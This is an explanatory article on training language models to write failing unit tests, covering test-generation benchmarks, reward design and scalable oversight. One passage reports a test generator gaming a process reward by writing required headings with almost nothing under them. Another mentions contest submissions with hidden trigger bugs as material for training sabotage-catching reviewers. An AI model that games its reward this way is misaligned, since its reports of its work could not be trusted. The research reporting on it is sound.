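# Training language models to write failing tests, for code repair and for scalable oversight

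## What a failing test is, and why train a model to write one

A unit test is a small check on a computer program. It pairs an input with the output a correct program should give. A programmer runs the program on that input, and the program passes if its output matches the expected one. If the outputs differ, something is wrong, usually the program. Programmers have written unit tests by hand for decades. Since about 2022, researchers have also had large language models write them, and they have begun to train models for the narrower task of reading a particular program and writing a *failing test* for it, which is an input the program handles incorrectly, paired with the correct output.

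A failing test gives whoever repairs the program, human or model, a concrete mistake to work from. A developer with ten candidate programs can also run tests on them and keep the one that passes the most (best-of-N selection). Test results can serve as rewards for training a model that writes code. AI safety researchers are also interested in failing tests because they may let people catch errors in programs they could not have written themselves.

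### The palindrome example

*Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a function that should take a number and return the next palindrome above it, meaning the next number that reads the same backwards. The paper's faulty version works for multiples of 10 but goes wrong elsewhere. It correctly returns 121 for the input 120, so the test "120 gives 121" passes and doesn't reveal the bug. The test "123 gives 131" exposes the bug because the program returns something else.

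Let $F$ be the set of all programs that solve a task correctly. A test $(x, y)$ is valid if $x$ is an input the task allows and $f(x) = y$ for every $f$ in $F$. In the palindrome task, a test with the input "apple" is invalid because the task doesn't allow that input, and the test $(120, 122)$ is invalid because 122 is not the correct output for 120. A valid test is a failing test for a program $g$ if $g(x) \neq y$.

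The phrase "for every $f$ in $F$" assumes that each input has exactly one right answer. Many tasks don't fit this assumption, and researchers often leave them out. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, started from 647 programming-contest problems and dropped 152 that accepted several answers or needed an interactive grader. Experimenters also can't run every correct program, so they use one they trust, the reference solution, and treat its output as the correct answer.

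A model that writes tests (a test generator) therefore has to do two separate things. It has to find an input that breaks the program, and it has to know the right answer for that input without a correct program to run. A test pairing 123 with 141 has a well-chosen input and a wrong answer, and a perfectly correct program would fail it. Prasad and colleagues measure the two abilities apart and then together. For $N$ faulty programs $g_i$ with reference solutions $r_i$, and one generated test $(x_i, y_i)$ for each:

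$$\text{bug-triggering rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\,r_i(x_i) \neq g_i(x_i)\,]$$

$$\text{output accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\,y_i = r_i(x_i)\,]$$

$$\text{joint success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\,r_i(x_i) \neq g_i(x_i) \text{ and } y_i = r_i(x_i)\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Some papers call the bug-triggering rate the "attack rate". Only the joint success rate counts complete failing tests.

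Prasad and colleagues then measured what models do without special training. They collected 170 programs with subtle bugs, each passing between 50% and 95% of its tests. They either asked models for any valid test without showing them the faulty program, or showed them the program and asked for a test it would fail.

| Model | Request | Bug-triggering rate (%) | Output accuracy (%) | Joint success rate (%) |
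|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | any valid test | 21.8 | 39.8 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | break this program | 40.6 | 26.9 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | any valid test | 26.3 | 57.3 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | break this program | 39.8 | 40.8 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | any valid test | 25.3 | 47.3 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | break this program | 52.0 | 48.4 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | any valid test | 23.9 | 57.3 | 17.3 |
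| GPT-4o | break this program | 54.5 | 60.4 | 33.3 |

For the two small models, trying to find bugs lowers accuracy so much that the joint success rate barely changes. Prasad and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because inputs that break programs tend to be edge cases whose correct outputs are hard to work out. The two larger models show no such loss of accuracy, so the trade-off looks more like a weakness of small models than a general feature of test writing. Even so, GPT-4o wrote a complete failing test only one time in three.

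Software engineers call the difficulty of knowing the right answer the oracle problem. Ma and Eistv (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, call it a major bottleneck in automated testing, and a growing one as non-experts come to rely on AI-generated code that they cannot validate. Showing the model the faulty program can make the problem worse, because the model tends to write tests that expect what the program does instead of what it was meant to do. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites experiments in which fault detection fell from 25% to about 14% when models wrote their tests from faulty code. But a test generator that never sees the faulty program has little information about which inputs might expose the fault.

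For newer models, the main difficulty has shifted to finding an input that breaks the program. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 recent models 173 faulty programs and told them that each had a bug. On average, 86% of the models' inputs were legal under the problem's rules, 64% broke the program, and 61% both broke it and came with the correct output. So a model that found a breaking input nearly always knew the correct output. But the programs came from contest-style problems with precise statements, and where the requirements are vague, working out the correct output may still be harder than finding the input.

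### Why hand-written tests run short

Writing tests takes time and skill, and most collections contain few tests per problem. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, counted an average of 7.77 tests per problem in HumanEval and 3.1 in MBPP, two widely used sets of Python exercises. They add that users of a coding assistant cannot be expected to supply tests for every request. Data for training a test generator is even scarcer. The generator needs examples of faulty programs with tests that they fail, and Prasad and colleagues found no dedicated dataset of that kind.

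Even test suites written by experts miss bugs. AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site, judges submissions with hidden official tests. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, had a coding agent write new tests for 106 AtCoder problems, giving it only the problem statement and one correct solution. They ran 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted on the new tests. After checking each disagreement against independently written solutions, they confirmed that 589 of the programs, or 2.9%, were buggy. Pooling findings from five agents raised the count to 906. On their own, the official tests were still better at identifying known bad programs, so the agents' tests work as a supplement to them.

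### Models that wrote tests without training for it

Automatic test writing is older than language models. Tools such as Randoop and EvoSuite search for inputs to a program and record what it currently does as the expected output, which assumes the program is already correct. The resulting tests can detect later changes in the program's behavior, but not mistakes that were there from the start.

CodeT (Chen et al., 2022) had a single model write 100 programs for each HumanEval problem and, separately, up to 500 tests. It ran every program on every test and grouped the programs that passed exactly the same tests. It scored each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they passed, then submitted a program from the top group. The reasoning is that wrong programs tend to be wrong in different ways, so a large group that passes the same tests is probably right.

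One of their cases shows why the number of programs matters. The task was to check whether every number in a list is below a threshold. A group of 30 programs that mishandled the boundary passed 226 tests, while a group of 61 correct programs passed only 218. At least eight of the model's tests must therefore have been wrong, and choosing the program that passed the most tests would have selected a faulty one. Multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests passed gave the correct group the higher score, 13,298 against 6,780.

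With OpenAI's strongest Codex model, this selection raised pass@1 on HumanEval, the share of problems for which a single submitted program passes all the hidden tests, from 47.0% to 65.8%. On the much harder CodeContests problems, pass@1 rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%. Agreement also doesn't help when the model misreads the question. In one ambiguous task, which depended on the sum of the first and last values in a list, a group of four programs that summed the whole list ranked narrowly above a group of three that correctly added only those two values.

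The next step was to feed test results back to the model. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) showed a model its own program and the result of running it, then asked for a correction. This raised GPT-4's score on MBPP from 72.8% to 80.6%, compared with at most 76.4% when the model could not run the code. However, the tests came with the problems. The model saw one of the three tests for each problem, and the other two stayed hidden for scoring.

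*Reflexion* (2023) removed that help and had GPT-4 write up to six tests of its own, then revise the program until it passed them. Pass@1 rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, because the tests written for MBPP missed more wrong programs. The loop stops and submits a program once it passes the model's own tests, and 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

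*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared such loops with writing new programs from scratch. When both methods produced the same total number of programs, writing new ones sometimes worked as well as repairing old ones. Repair improved with better feedback. When human programmers explained the bugs instead of GPT-4, the share of GPT-4's repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-4 could fix more bugs than it could diagnose, which is a good reason to work on diagnosis separately.

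### Checking work that one could not produce

Ordinary training relies on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. That becomes a problem once a model is more capable than the people marking its work. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people or weaker models judge work they could not reliably judge unaided. Ansh, in a post on the forum LessWrong, describes these methods as attempts to strengthen the overseer, often by involving the AI system in the process, for instance by having one copy argue against another. Much of this rests on the hope that checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with a sudoku, which takes a minute to check and much longer to solve.

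Failing tests fit the hope unusually well in one respect, because anyone can run one. In the palindrome case, a person who cannot read code can see that the program did not return 131, and can confirm that 131 is right by checking that no number from 124 to 130 reads the same backwards. This makes it attractive to have a weaker model review a stronger model's code, since people can check the reviewer's objection without having to trust the reviewer.

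Finding a failing test can be much harder for a model than writing a correct program. In early 2025, Sinha and colleagues gave models 324 faulty contest programs. OpenAI's o3-mini found a failing test for fewer than 9% of them, although, judging by its contest rating, it could solve about 48% of the same problems from scratch. Showing it a correct solution hardly helped.

Those scores are now out of date, but the newer ones are still mixed. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of the problems and wrote a complete failing test for 69% of the faulty programs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 58% and wrote one for 71%. Whether it is easier to solve a problem or to write a failing test seems to depend on the model, and probably on its training.

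The expected output also has to be right, and this is harder for an overseer to check than the palindrome example suggests. With an input of a thousand numbers, a person may have no way to confirm the answer by eye, and the test then shows only that the program and the test generator disagree. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also points out that an input that demonstrably breaks a program proves it faulty, but failing to find one does not prove the program correct.

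### How a model learns to write tests

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers take a model that already handles language and code, show it many pairs of a request and a good response, and adjust its parameters to make the good response more probable. Formally, training lowers $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the request and $y_t$ is the $t$-th piece of the response. Here the request contains a task and a faulty program, and the response is a failing test. Prasad and colleagues trained their test generator, UTGen, this way. A drawback is that the model learns to reproduce only the inputs in the examples, though many others may break the same program.

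Reinforcement learning from execution results doesn't require example tests for the model to copy. The model writes a test, a computer runs it on the faulty program and on the reference solution, and the outcome determines a numerical reward. Training then makes responses like those that earned high rewards more likely. Only the scoring step uses the reference solution, so the trained model can write tests without one.

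Many of these projects use a version called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each faulty program the model writes a whole group of attempts, and GRPO scores each attempt against the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward. (The original method also divides by the group's standard deviation.) Suppose two of eight tests break the program and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the two that broke the program score +0.75 and the other six score −0.25, and training pushes the model towards writing tests like those two. If all eight earn 0, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that program.

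That last case is common when bugs are subtle, and one remedy is partial credit. Deng and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model with GRPO, giving small rewards for a legal input and reserving 0.75 of a possible 1.00 for an input that broke the program. The share of faulty programs the model could break rose from 40.6% to 62.7%. Claude Opus 4.8, with no such training and no tools, reached 75.7% on the same programs, so a large general model can still outperform a smaller one trained for the task. These figures measure only how often the models triggered a bug. The models did not have to state the right answer, because the reference solution supplied it.

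## Making training examples from correct and faulty programs

Faulty programs paired with failing tests are scarce, but correct programs are plentiful and easy to break. To build the training data for UTGen, Prasad and colleagues took coding exercises, had a model introduce errors into the solutions, and kept the inputs on which the correct and faulty versions gave different outputs.

### The UTGen recipe

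The exercises came from Tulu-3, a public collection of about 939,300 prompts and responses for training language models. Prasad and colleagues kept the 48,300 that involved Python functions and whose code ran without errors. They used each prompt as the task description and the code in its response as the reference solution. They did not check whether the code was correct, but assumed it was, because people or leading models had written it. If a reference solution is wrong, the test generator learns wrong answers from it.

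The model to be trained then breaks each solution by playing a teaching assistant who has to introduce mistakes that programming students might realistically make. The faulty version should fail at least one test that the original passes, and it must not contain comments that reveal the mistake. With two faulty versions per solution, the pool holds up to about 96,600 faulty programs.

Next, the same model reads the task and a faulty program $g$ and makes five attempts to find an input on which $g$ gives the wrong output. Both $g$ and the reference solution $f$ are run on each input $x$, and the test $(x, f(x))$ is kept only if $f(x) \neq g(x)$. In the palindrome task, this drops the input 120, which both programs handle correctly, and keeps the test "123 gives 131". The expected output always comes from running the reference solution, so the model doesn't need to work it out. If all five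 attempts fail, the faulty program is left out of the data.

When the test generator is in use, however, it has no reference solution to run and must work out the correct output by reasoning. Prasad and colleagues therefore add a written rationale to each training example. They show the model the task, the input and the correct output, and ask it to explain step by step, without writing the function, why that output is right. In their sample rationale, a function that checks whether a string contains every vowel should reject "BCDEFG", because a letter-by-letter check finds only "e". The rationale comes before the output in the finished example, so the model learns to reason before it answers. However, a model that has been shown the correct output can write a plausible explanation that contains a mistake, and the method has no step for catching this.

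The last step is supervised fine-tuning on the finished examples, which took only about 20 GPU-hours for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model generated its own training data. The small models produced about 30,000 examples each and Qwen2.5 32B produced nearly 70,000, presumably because the larger model was better at breaking programs and at finding inputs that exposed the faults. Comparing model sizes therefore also means comparing different amounts of training data.

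### What the training changed

Prasad and colleagues designed the recipe to address the trade-off in small models, whose output accuracy falls when they look for bugs. The table compares each model's results before and after training when it is asked for a failing test. The 170 faulty programs are the set, called MBPP+Fix (Hard), on which they first measured the trade-off.

| Model | Bug-triggering rate (%), before → after | Output accuracy (%), before → after | Joint success rate (%), before → after |
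|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.0 → 41.2 | 37.1 → 48.2 | 11.5 → 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6 → 41.4 | 26.9 → 47.8 | 9.6 → 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8 → 42.0 | 40.8 → 58.0 | 14.7 → 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 52.0 → 56.1 | 48.4 → 59.2 | 29.4 → 34.7 |

The joint success rate rose by five to seven points for all four models. This is a modest gain, equal to about nine to twelve more complete failing tests on 170 programs.

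Nearly all of the improvement came from more accurate expected outputs. Output accuracy rose by 11 to 21 points, while the bug-triggering rate rose by at most four. This is probably because a faulty program enters the training data only if the model, before any training, can find an input that makes it fail within five attempts. Bugs too subtle for the model to find never become examples, so it mostly practises on inputs it could already have found. The expected outputs, however, come from the reference solution, so they can be right where the model would have been wrong. Reinforcement learning doesn't have the same limit, since it can reward a model for a bug-triggering input that it finds only once in many tries.

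Even after training, about two in five of the best model's tests had a wrong expected output. This is a serious problem for program repair, so Prasad and colleagues paired UTGen with UTDebug, a repair procedure that tolerates some bad tests. UTGen was also worse at finding bugs on harder problems. In *ATGen* (2025), its 7B version exposed bugs in only 16.2% of the programs.

The trained Qwen2.5 32B had a joint success rate of 34.7% on the 170 programs, compared with 33.3% for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which were leading general models in early 2025. The difference is only two or three programs, and much stronger general models have come out since.

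### Why subtle bugs matter

MBPP+Fix (Hard) is difficult because its faulty programs are mostly correct. Prasad and colleagues began with 375 problems from MBPP+, a version of the MBPP exercises with many more tests, about 107 per problem. For each problem, they sampled 16 programs from six small models and picked one at random from those that passed 50% to 95% of the tests. The chosen programs pass 75% of their tests on average. They get the main idea right and typically mishandle a corner case.

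They also tested on two easier sets. MBPP+Fix contains 325 wrong programs sampled from the same models without the 50% floor. HE+Fix contains 158 programs in which people deliberately inserted a bug, and every one of those programs fails all of its tests. Here are the joint success rates for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Set | Tests the faulty programs pass (%) | Untrained, any valid test (%) | Untrained, failing test (%) | UTGen (%) |
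|---|---|---|---|---|
| HE+Fix | 0 | 86.5 | 53.9 | 72.5 |
| MBPP+Fix | 24 | 30.4 | 22.6 | 32.8 |
| MBPP+Fix (Hard) | 75 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 20.2 |

Almost any input exposes the crudest bugs, so the best approach is to choose an easy input and get the answer right. Looking for a clever input only makes the answer harder to work out. On these bugs, the untrained base model did best when it wasn't looking for bugs, and it beat UTGen, which is trained to look for them. When the bugs are subtler, UTGen beats the base model.

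The same reasoning applies to training data. If most of the faulty programs are badly broken, a model can succeed without reading them closely, so training on them does little to teach close reading. UTGen's recipe doesn't control how badly broken the programs are. It prompts for realistic mistakes and keeps any program whose output differs from the correct program's on at least one input. A cutoff like the one used for MBPP+Fix (Hard) would be easy to add wherever the problems come with enough tests.

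### Bugs from models and bugs from people

Adding bugs to a correct solution takes very little work, and the original serves as the reference solution, so this method works on any collection of correct code. The resulting examples are likely to contain small mistakes, such as a wrong boundary or a missing case, because the model starts from working code and changes part of it. They are less likely to include programs built on the wrong idea from the start. The bugs also reflect one model's predictions of the mistakes students make, and they can become unrealistic if a model is rewarded for inventing them.

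Wrong answers sampled from models are real mistakes, made while trying to solve the problem. They are the natural choice for training a test generator that will mainly check model-written code. Prasad and colleagues found that models had more trouble repairing these programs than programs with bugs that people had inserted. However, identifying the wrong answers requires good hidden tests, which are scarce. Sampled bugs also go out of date as models improve. Those in MBPP+Fix come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a test generator trained on them may not be prepared for the rarer mistakes of a much stronger model.

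Bugs that people insert on purpose can be very obvious, as in HE+Fix, or nearly impossible to find by testing. Sinha and colleagues found the second kind while collecting wrong submissions to Codeforces, a large programming contest site. In 21 of them, about 6% of the candidates at that stage, the programmer had planted code that gives a wrong answer only when one specific and unlikely number appears in the input. They suspect this was meant to bait other contestants, who earn points for breaking a rival's program. An expert read through the submissions and removed the planted ones. Finding such a trigger requires reading the code, since random inputs would almost never hit it, but it doesn't require understanding the algorithm. These discarded programs might be the most useful ones for training a reviewer to catch sabotage.

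### Contest submissions and the inputs that broke them

Programming contests are the richest source of human mistakes in code. On Codeforces, a contestant whose program has passed the initial tests can still lose the points if a rival "hacks" it by finding an input on which it fails. The rival loses points for a failed attempt, and so has some reason to read the program carefully first. Each successful hack is an input that a person found to make one particular program fail, which is very close to what a test generator has to produce.

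Hort and Moonen collected these records for *Codehacks* in November 2024. They found 1,002,339 hacking attempts, of which 393,382 (39%) had succeeded. About three quarters of the successful hacks made the program print a wrong answer, and most of the others made it exceed the time limit. The site abbreviates long inputs, so 104,765 of the successful hacks can't be reproduced. The remaining 288,617 cover 5,578 problems.

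The data's main weakness for training is that the code for many of the broken programs is missing. The site's rules bar automated crawlers from the source code, so Hort and Moonen matched the hacks against a collection of submissions from 2018 and recovered the code of only 2,196 broken programs. The rest of the data shows only which inputs tend to break programs for a given problem. Hort and Moonen suggest using it to train a model that writes difficult inputs from the problem description alone. Such a model might learn general habits, like trying the smallest and largest legal values, but it would not learn to read a program and find its particular mistake, which is what helped on MBPP+Fix (Hard).

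The missing long inputs probably also skew the data. A hacker often needs an input of the maximum size to make a slow program run out of time, so hacks of this kind are likely to be missing most often. How hard a hack was to find also depends on how thorough the site's initial tests were. If those tests covered few cases, an obvious input may have been enough.

To pick out harder cases, Sinha and colleagues gave first priority to submissions that had passed every official test but were broken by a hack after the contest, then to those that had passed many tests before failing. To remove programs that break easily, they had a model write a random input generator from the problem statement alone and ran it for up to a minute against each program. They discarded the 58 of 403 programs (14%) that its inputs broke. The same filter could remove easy examples from training data with little computation.

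Raw contest submissions are also repetitive, because many contestants make the same mistake. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) therefore selects a varied set of wrong programs for each problem, and reports that the best method, using Claude 4, exposed less than 63% of them. When a test generator reads one program at a time, each test only needs to catch one bug, so variety has to come from the training set as a whole. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026), for example, judges each test only against the wrong program it was written for.

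Contest data includes slow programs, which the other sources mostly lack. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) collected 100,000 wrong submissions to 500 Codeforces problems and asked 19 models for an input that would expose the fault in a given program. The best model, Qwen3-32B, succeeded 43.8% of the time. It exposed 52.2% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 21.2% of those that ran out of time. Two expert contestants reached 93.3% on a sample of 20 problems.

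### TCGBench

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate Reliable Test Case Generators?*, built TCGBench, a benchmark of bugs in human-written programs, and also trained a model on a small set of such bugs. (A larger collection in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) has the same name.) TCGBench has 208 problems, of which 129 come from a Chinese olympiad for school students and 79 are standard exercises in implementing a well-known algorithm. Cao and colleagues kept only problems that OpenAI's o1-mini could solve in one attempt, so that if a model failed to find a bug, misunderstanding the task was unlikely to be the reason. For each problem they chose five wrong submissions that passed at least 60% of the contest site's tests.

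The model reads the problem and a wrong submission, explains the mistake, and writes a short Python program that prints an input. The program can print a far longer input than the model could write out directly. An attempt succeeds if a correct program handles the input and the wrong one crashes, runs out of time or gives a different output. The model doesn't have to give the correct output, so these scores correspond to the bug-triggering rate and are not comparable with UTGen's joint success rates.

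One of the wrong submissions shows that a bug written by a person can depend on a single date. The task is to count the dates between two given days that are palindromes when written as eight digits, such as 20100102 for 2 January 2010. The program always gives February 28 days. The only 29 February that is a palindrome falls in 9220, a leap year, so the program makes a mistake only when the range includes that date. A person who had not seen the code would have little reason to try it.

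Each model made ten attempts per program. If $c$ of the ten succeed, the chance that a random selection of $k$ attempts contains at least one success is

$$\text{success@}k = 1 - \binom{10-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{10}{k}$$

With two successes in ten, for example, success@1 is 20% and success@5 is 78%. Cao and colleagues also recruited six students with at least three years of contest experience and gave them 15 minutes per program.

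| | Olympiad, success@1 (%) | Olympiad, success@10 (%) | Standard exercises, success@1 (%) | Standard exercises, success@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.6 | 91.6 | 42.1 | 76.6 |
| o3-mini | 62.7 | 83.9 | 49.2 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.7 | 80.0 | 44.1 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | – | – | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | – | – | 40.2 | 91.7 |
| Human contestants | 90.1 | – | 82.1 | – |

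The humans were well ahead on a single attempt. With ten attempts, GPT-4o overtook the two reasoning models, which suggests that its guesses were less reliable but more varied. Ten attempts are most useful with a reference solution, because without one it is hard to tell which of the ten inputs has exposed a bug.

Cao and colleagues took 66 of the wrong olympiad submissions. For each, they wrote an explanation of the error, a way to construct an input that exposes it, and a program that prints such an input. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on these examples raised its success@1 on the standard exercises from 28.3% to 40.2%, and its success@10 from 56.7% to 91.7%. Part of the gain must come from learning to answer in the right form, because the base model often failed to produce a usable answer at all. Given a program for solving linear equations, for example, it wrote about the longest common subsequence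 of two sequences and then fell into repetition. The fine-tuned model also became biased towards diagnosing common mistakes. It often blamed integer overflow or an array index out of range, even in programs that guarded against them.

The written diagnoses also helped without training. When the prompt included the diagnosis and the instructions for breaking the program, o3-mini succeeded on its first attempt 83.2% of the time on the annotated programs, compared with 62.7% on the full olympiad set without such help. So the model could usually build a failing input once it knew what the mistake was. When bugs are subtle, explaining why a program is wrong, as Cao and colleagues' diagnoses do, may be more valuable than explaining why an output is correct, as UTGen's rationales do.

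### Newer scores

General models have since become much better at exposing bugs in human-written programs. For *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) gathered about 6,000 wrong submissions that had passed the tests in a public dataset. They built an agent that can run the target program, probe it with small inputs and revise a failed attempt. The agent found failing tests for 64.8% of the submissions with DeepSeek V3.2, 51.4% with GPT-5 Mini and 35.7% with a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Switching off DeepSeek's step-by-step reasoning lowered its score to 23.8%. A reference solution again supplied the expected outputs.

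According to Salesforce, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a test that exposed the fault in 80% of programs when told that a bug was present, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in less than 70%. UTGen's training mainly helped models predict a test's expected output, which newer models nearly always get right once they have found an input that exposes the fault. More examples that teach output prediction would probably add little for these models, and the faulty programs worth collecting are those for which the model cannot yet find such an input.

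## Rewarding a model for tests that expose bugs

UTGen's training data was limited to bugs the model could already trigger. Reinforcement learning can take a test generator beyond those bugs, and what it learns then depends on what its developers reward. They must decide how much to reward a test if its input triggers a bug but its expected output is wrong, or if its expected output is correct but its input triggers no bug.

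### Half credit or none

Let $b$ equal 1 if a test's input triggers the bug and 0 otherwise, and let $c$ equal 1 if its expected output is correct and 0 otherwise. An additive reward, $b + c$, gives one point for each condition the test meets. A gated reward, $b \times c$, gives one point only if the test meets both.

Suppose a model writes eight tests for the faulty palindrome function. One is a complete failing test, "123 gives 131". Three are correct but harmless, like "120 gives 121". One is a near miss, "123 gives 141", whose input breaks the program but whose stated answer is wrong. The other three, like "120 gives 122", have harmless inputs and wrong answers. The GRPO scores below are divided by the group's standard deviation, as in the original method.

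The additive rewards have an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.66. For the gated rewards the figures are 0.125 and 0.33.

| Test | Number in the group | Additive reward | GRPO score | Gated reward | GRPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the program, correct output | 1 | 2 | +1.89 | 1 | +2.65 |
| Harmless input, correct output | 3 | 1 | +0.38 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Breaks the program, wrong output | 1 | 1 | +0.38 | 0 | −0.38 |
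| Harmless input, wrong output | 3 | 0 | −1.13 | 0 | −0.38 |

Under the additive reward, "120 gives 121" and "123 gives 141" get equal credit, so a model can do fairly well by mastering only the easier half of the job. The gated reward prevents this, but it is sparser. Training discourages a half-right test as strongly as a completely wrong one, and the model learns nothing from a group in which no test fully succeeds.

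*ATGen* compares these rewards on a fixed set of faulty programs written by GPT-4o-mini:

| Reward | Bug-triggering rate (%) | Output accuracy (%) | Joint success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 62.6 | 44.7 | 30.1 |
| Gated | 47.5 | 67.7 | 29.7 |
| Both combined | 47.1 | 65.6 | 30.3 |

With the additive reward, the model learned to write inputs that break programs, but it got the output right for only about half of them. With the gated reward, it broke fewer programs and was right more often. The joint success rate was about 30% with both rewards, so ATGen then replaces the fixed set of bugs with harder ones during training. The choice of reward still matters to users of the tests. Someone with a reference solution can compute the outputs and would prefer the model trained on the additive reward, which breaks 63% of the programs. Without a reference solution, the model trained on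 the gated reward is safer, because about a third of its tests have wrong outputs, compared with more than half for the other model.

Some of the trouble comes from adding the two rewards together before comparing the tests. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead applies GRPO's formula to each reward separately and then adds the results. In the palindrome group, only two of the eight tests break the program while four have correct outputs, so breaking the program raises a test's score more than having a correct output does. The near miss would score +0.73 and the harmless correct tests +0.42, before a final rescaling across the training batch. The method did better than ordinary GRPO on tool use, mathematics and code writing, but the experiments didn't include test generation.

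The same work has some evidence for gating. When one reward was much easier to earn than another, the model optimized for the easy one first, even after the researchers halved its weight. Withholding the easy reward until the model had earned the hard one worked better. This raised accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 53.1% to 57.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model rewarded for both correct and short answers. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) combines gating with a remedy for sparse rewards. A test with a wrong output earns nothing, while a correct one earns extra for each additional faulty program it breaks.

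### Scoring the reasoning as well as the test

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the additive reward but changes how it treats complete failing tests and near misses. Its method, SCALF, has the model write its reasoning in three steps, analyzing the bug, designing an input, and working out the correct output. Ordinary GRPO gives every word of a response the same score, so a confused analysis that happens to lead to a good test gets as much credit as a sound one.

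The training programs come from CodeContests+, a collection of contest problems with correct and incorrect human submissions. Gan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder 32B write eight tests for each faulty program, and discarded the programs for which all eight succeeded or all eight failed. This removes many of the groups in which every test would earn the same reward. It also removes the subtlest bugs, so, as with UTGen, a model's ability to expose bugs limits how difficult the training data can be, although the model used here is larger.

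Gan and colleagues trained a second model, called a process reward model, to score individual steps. To label a step for training, they cut the response off after that step and had a model finish it eight times. The share of these continuations that produced a complete failing test estimates how promising the response was at that point. A step generally counted as good if this share was at least 0.9 times what it had been before the step. For example, if four of eight continuations succeeded before the model chose its input and only two of eight did afterwards, choosing that input was a bad step. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then judged every step independently, and they kept only the responses on which both methods agreed on every step, 23,100 out of 55,200. The finished process reward model agreed with human-checked labels on 77% of 450 steps.

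In training the test generator, step $t$ of response $i$ earns

$$R_{i,t} = b_i + c_i + b_i c_i \, p_{i,t}$$

where $p_{i,t}$ is the process reward model's score, between 0 and 1. (A badly formatted response loses a point.) GRPO then compares each step with the same step in the other responses. Because of the factor $b_i c_i$, the step scores count only in responses that end in a complete failing test.

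The step scores have little effect when only one response in a group succeeds. In the palindrome group, GRPO would give +2.27 to a step of the successful response that scored 0.9, and would still give +2.01 to a step that scored 0.2. The step scores matter more when several responses succeed and some of them reasoned better than others.

Step scores helped only when they were restricted to complete successes. Without step scores, the 7-billion-parameter model had a joint success rate of 25.2% on CodeContests+. The rate fell to 23.3% with step scores on every response and 24.0% with scores only on responses that were right in at least one respect, but rose to 27.7% with scores only on complete successes. When every response received step scores, the model learned to write the required headings with almost nothing under them. One response's entire analysis of the bug was "Logical flaw." The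 process reward model had learned from responses with real reasoning, and its scores for empty ones were unreliable.

### Learning from near misses

Near misses get different treatment. When the model writes "123 gives 141", the reference solution can supply the correct output, 131. SCALF then runs the same model over its own response a second time, with the correct output and the results of running the programs added to the prompt. At each position in the response, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and knowing the answer changes those probabilities. Training moves the model's ordinary predictions towards the informed ones by lowering

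$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_k^{\text{without answer}} \,\|\, \pi_k^{\text{with answer}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the length of the response in tokens (words or pieces of words), each $\pi_k$ is a set of probabilities for the $k$-th token, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Researchers call this self-distillation because the model acts as its own teacher. For near misses, which made up about 8% to 12% of responses during training, it replaces the usual GRPO update. UTGen's rationales also came from a model that had seen the correct output, but they explained answers to inputs chosen in advance, whereas SCALF corrects the model on inputs the model has just found.

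The table compares SCALF with UTGen and ATGen, which Gan and colleagues retrained on the same programs. TestCase-Eval is Yang and colleagues' collection of wrong Codeforces submissions.

| Model | CodeContests+, bug-triggering rate (%) | CodeContests+, output accuracy (%) | CodeContests+, joint success (%) | TestCase-Eval, joint success (%) | MBPP+Fix (Hard), joint success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
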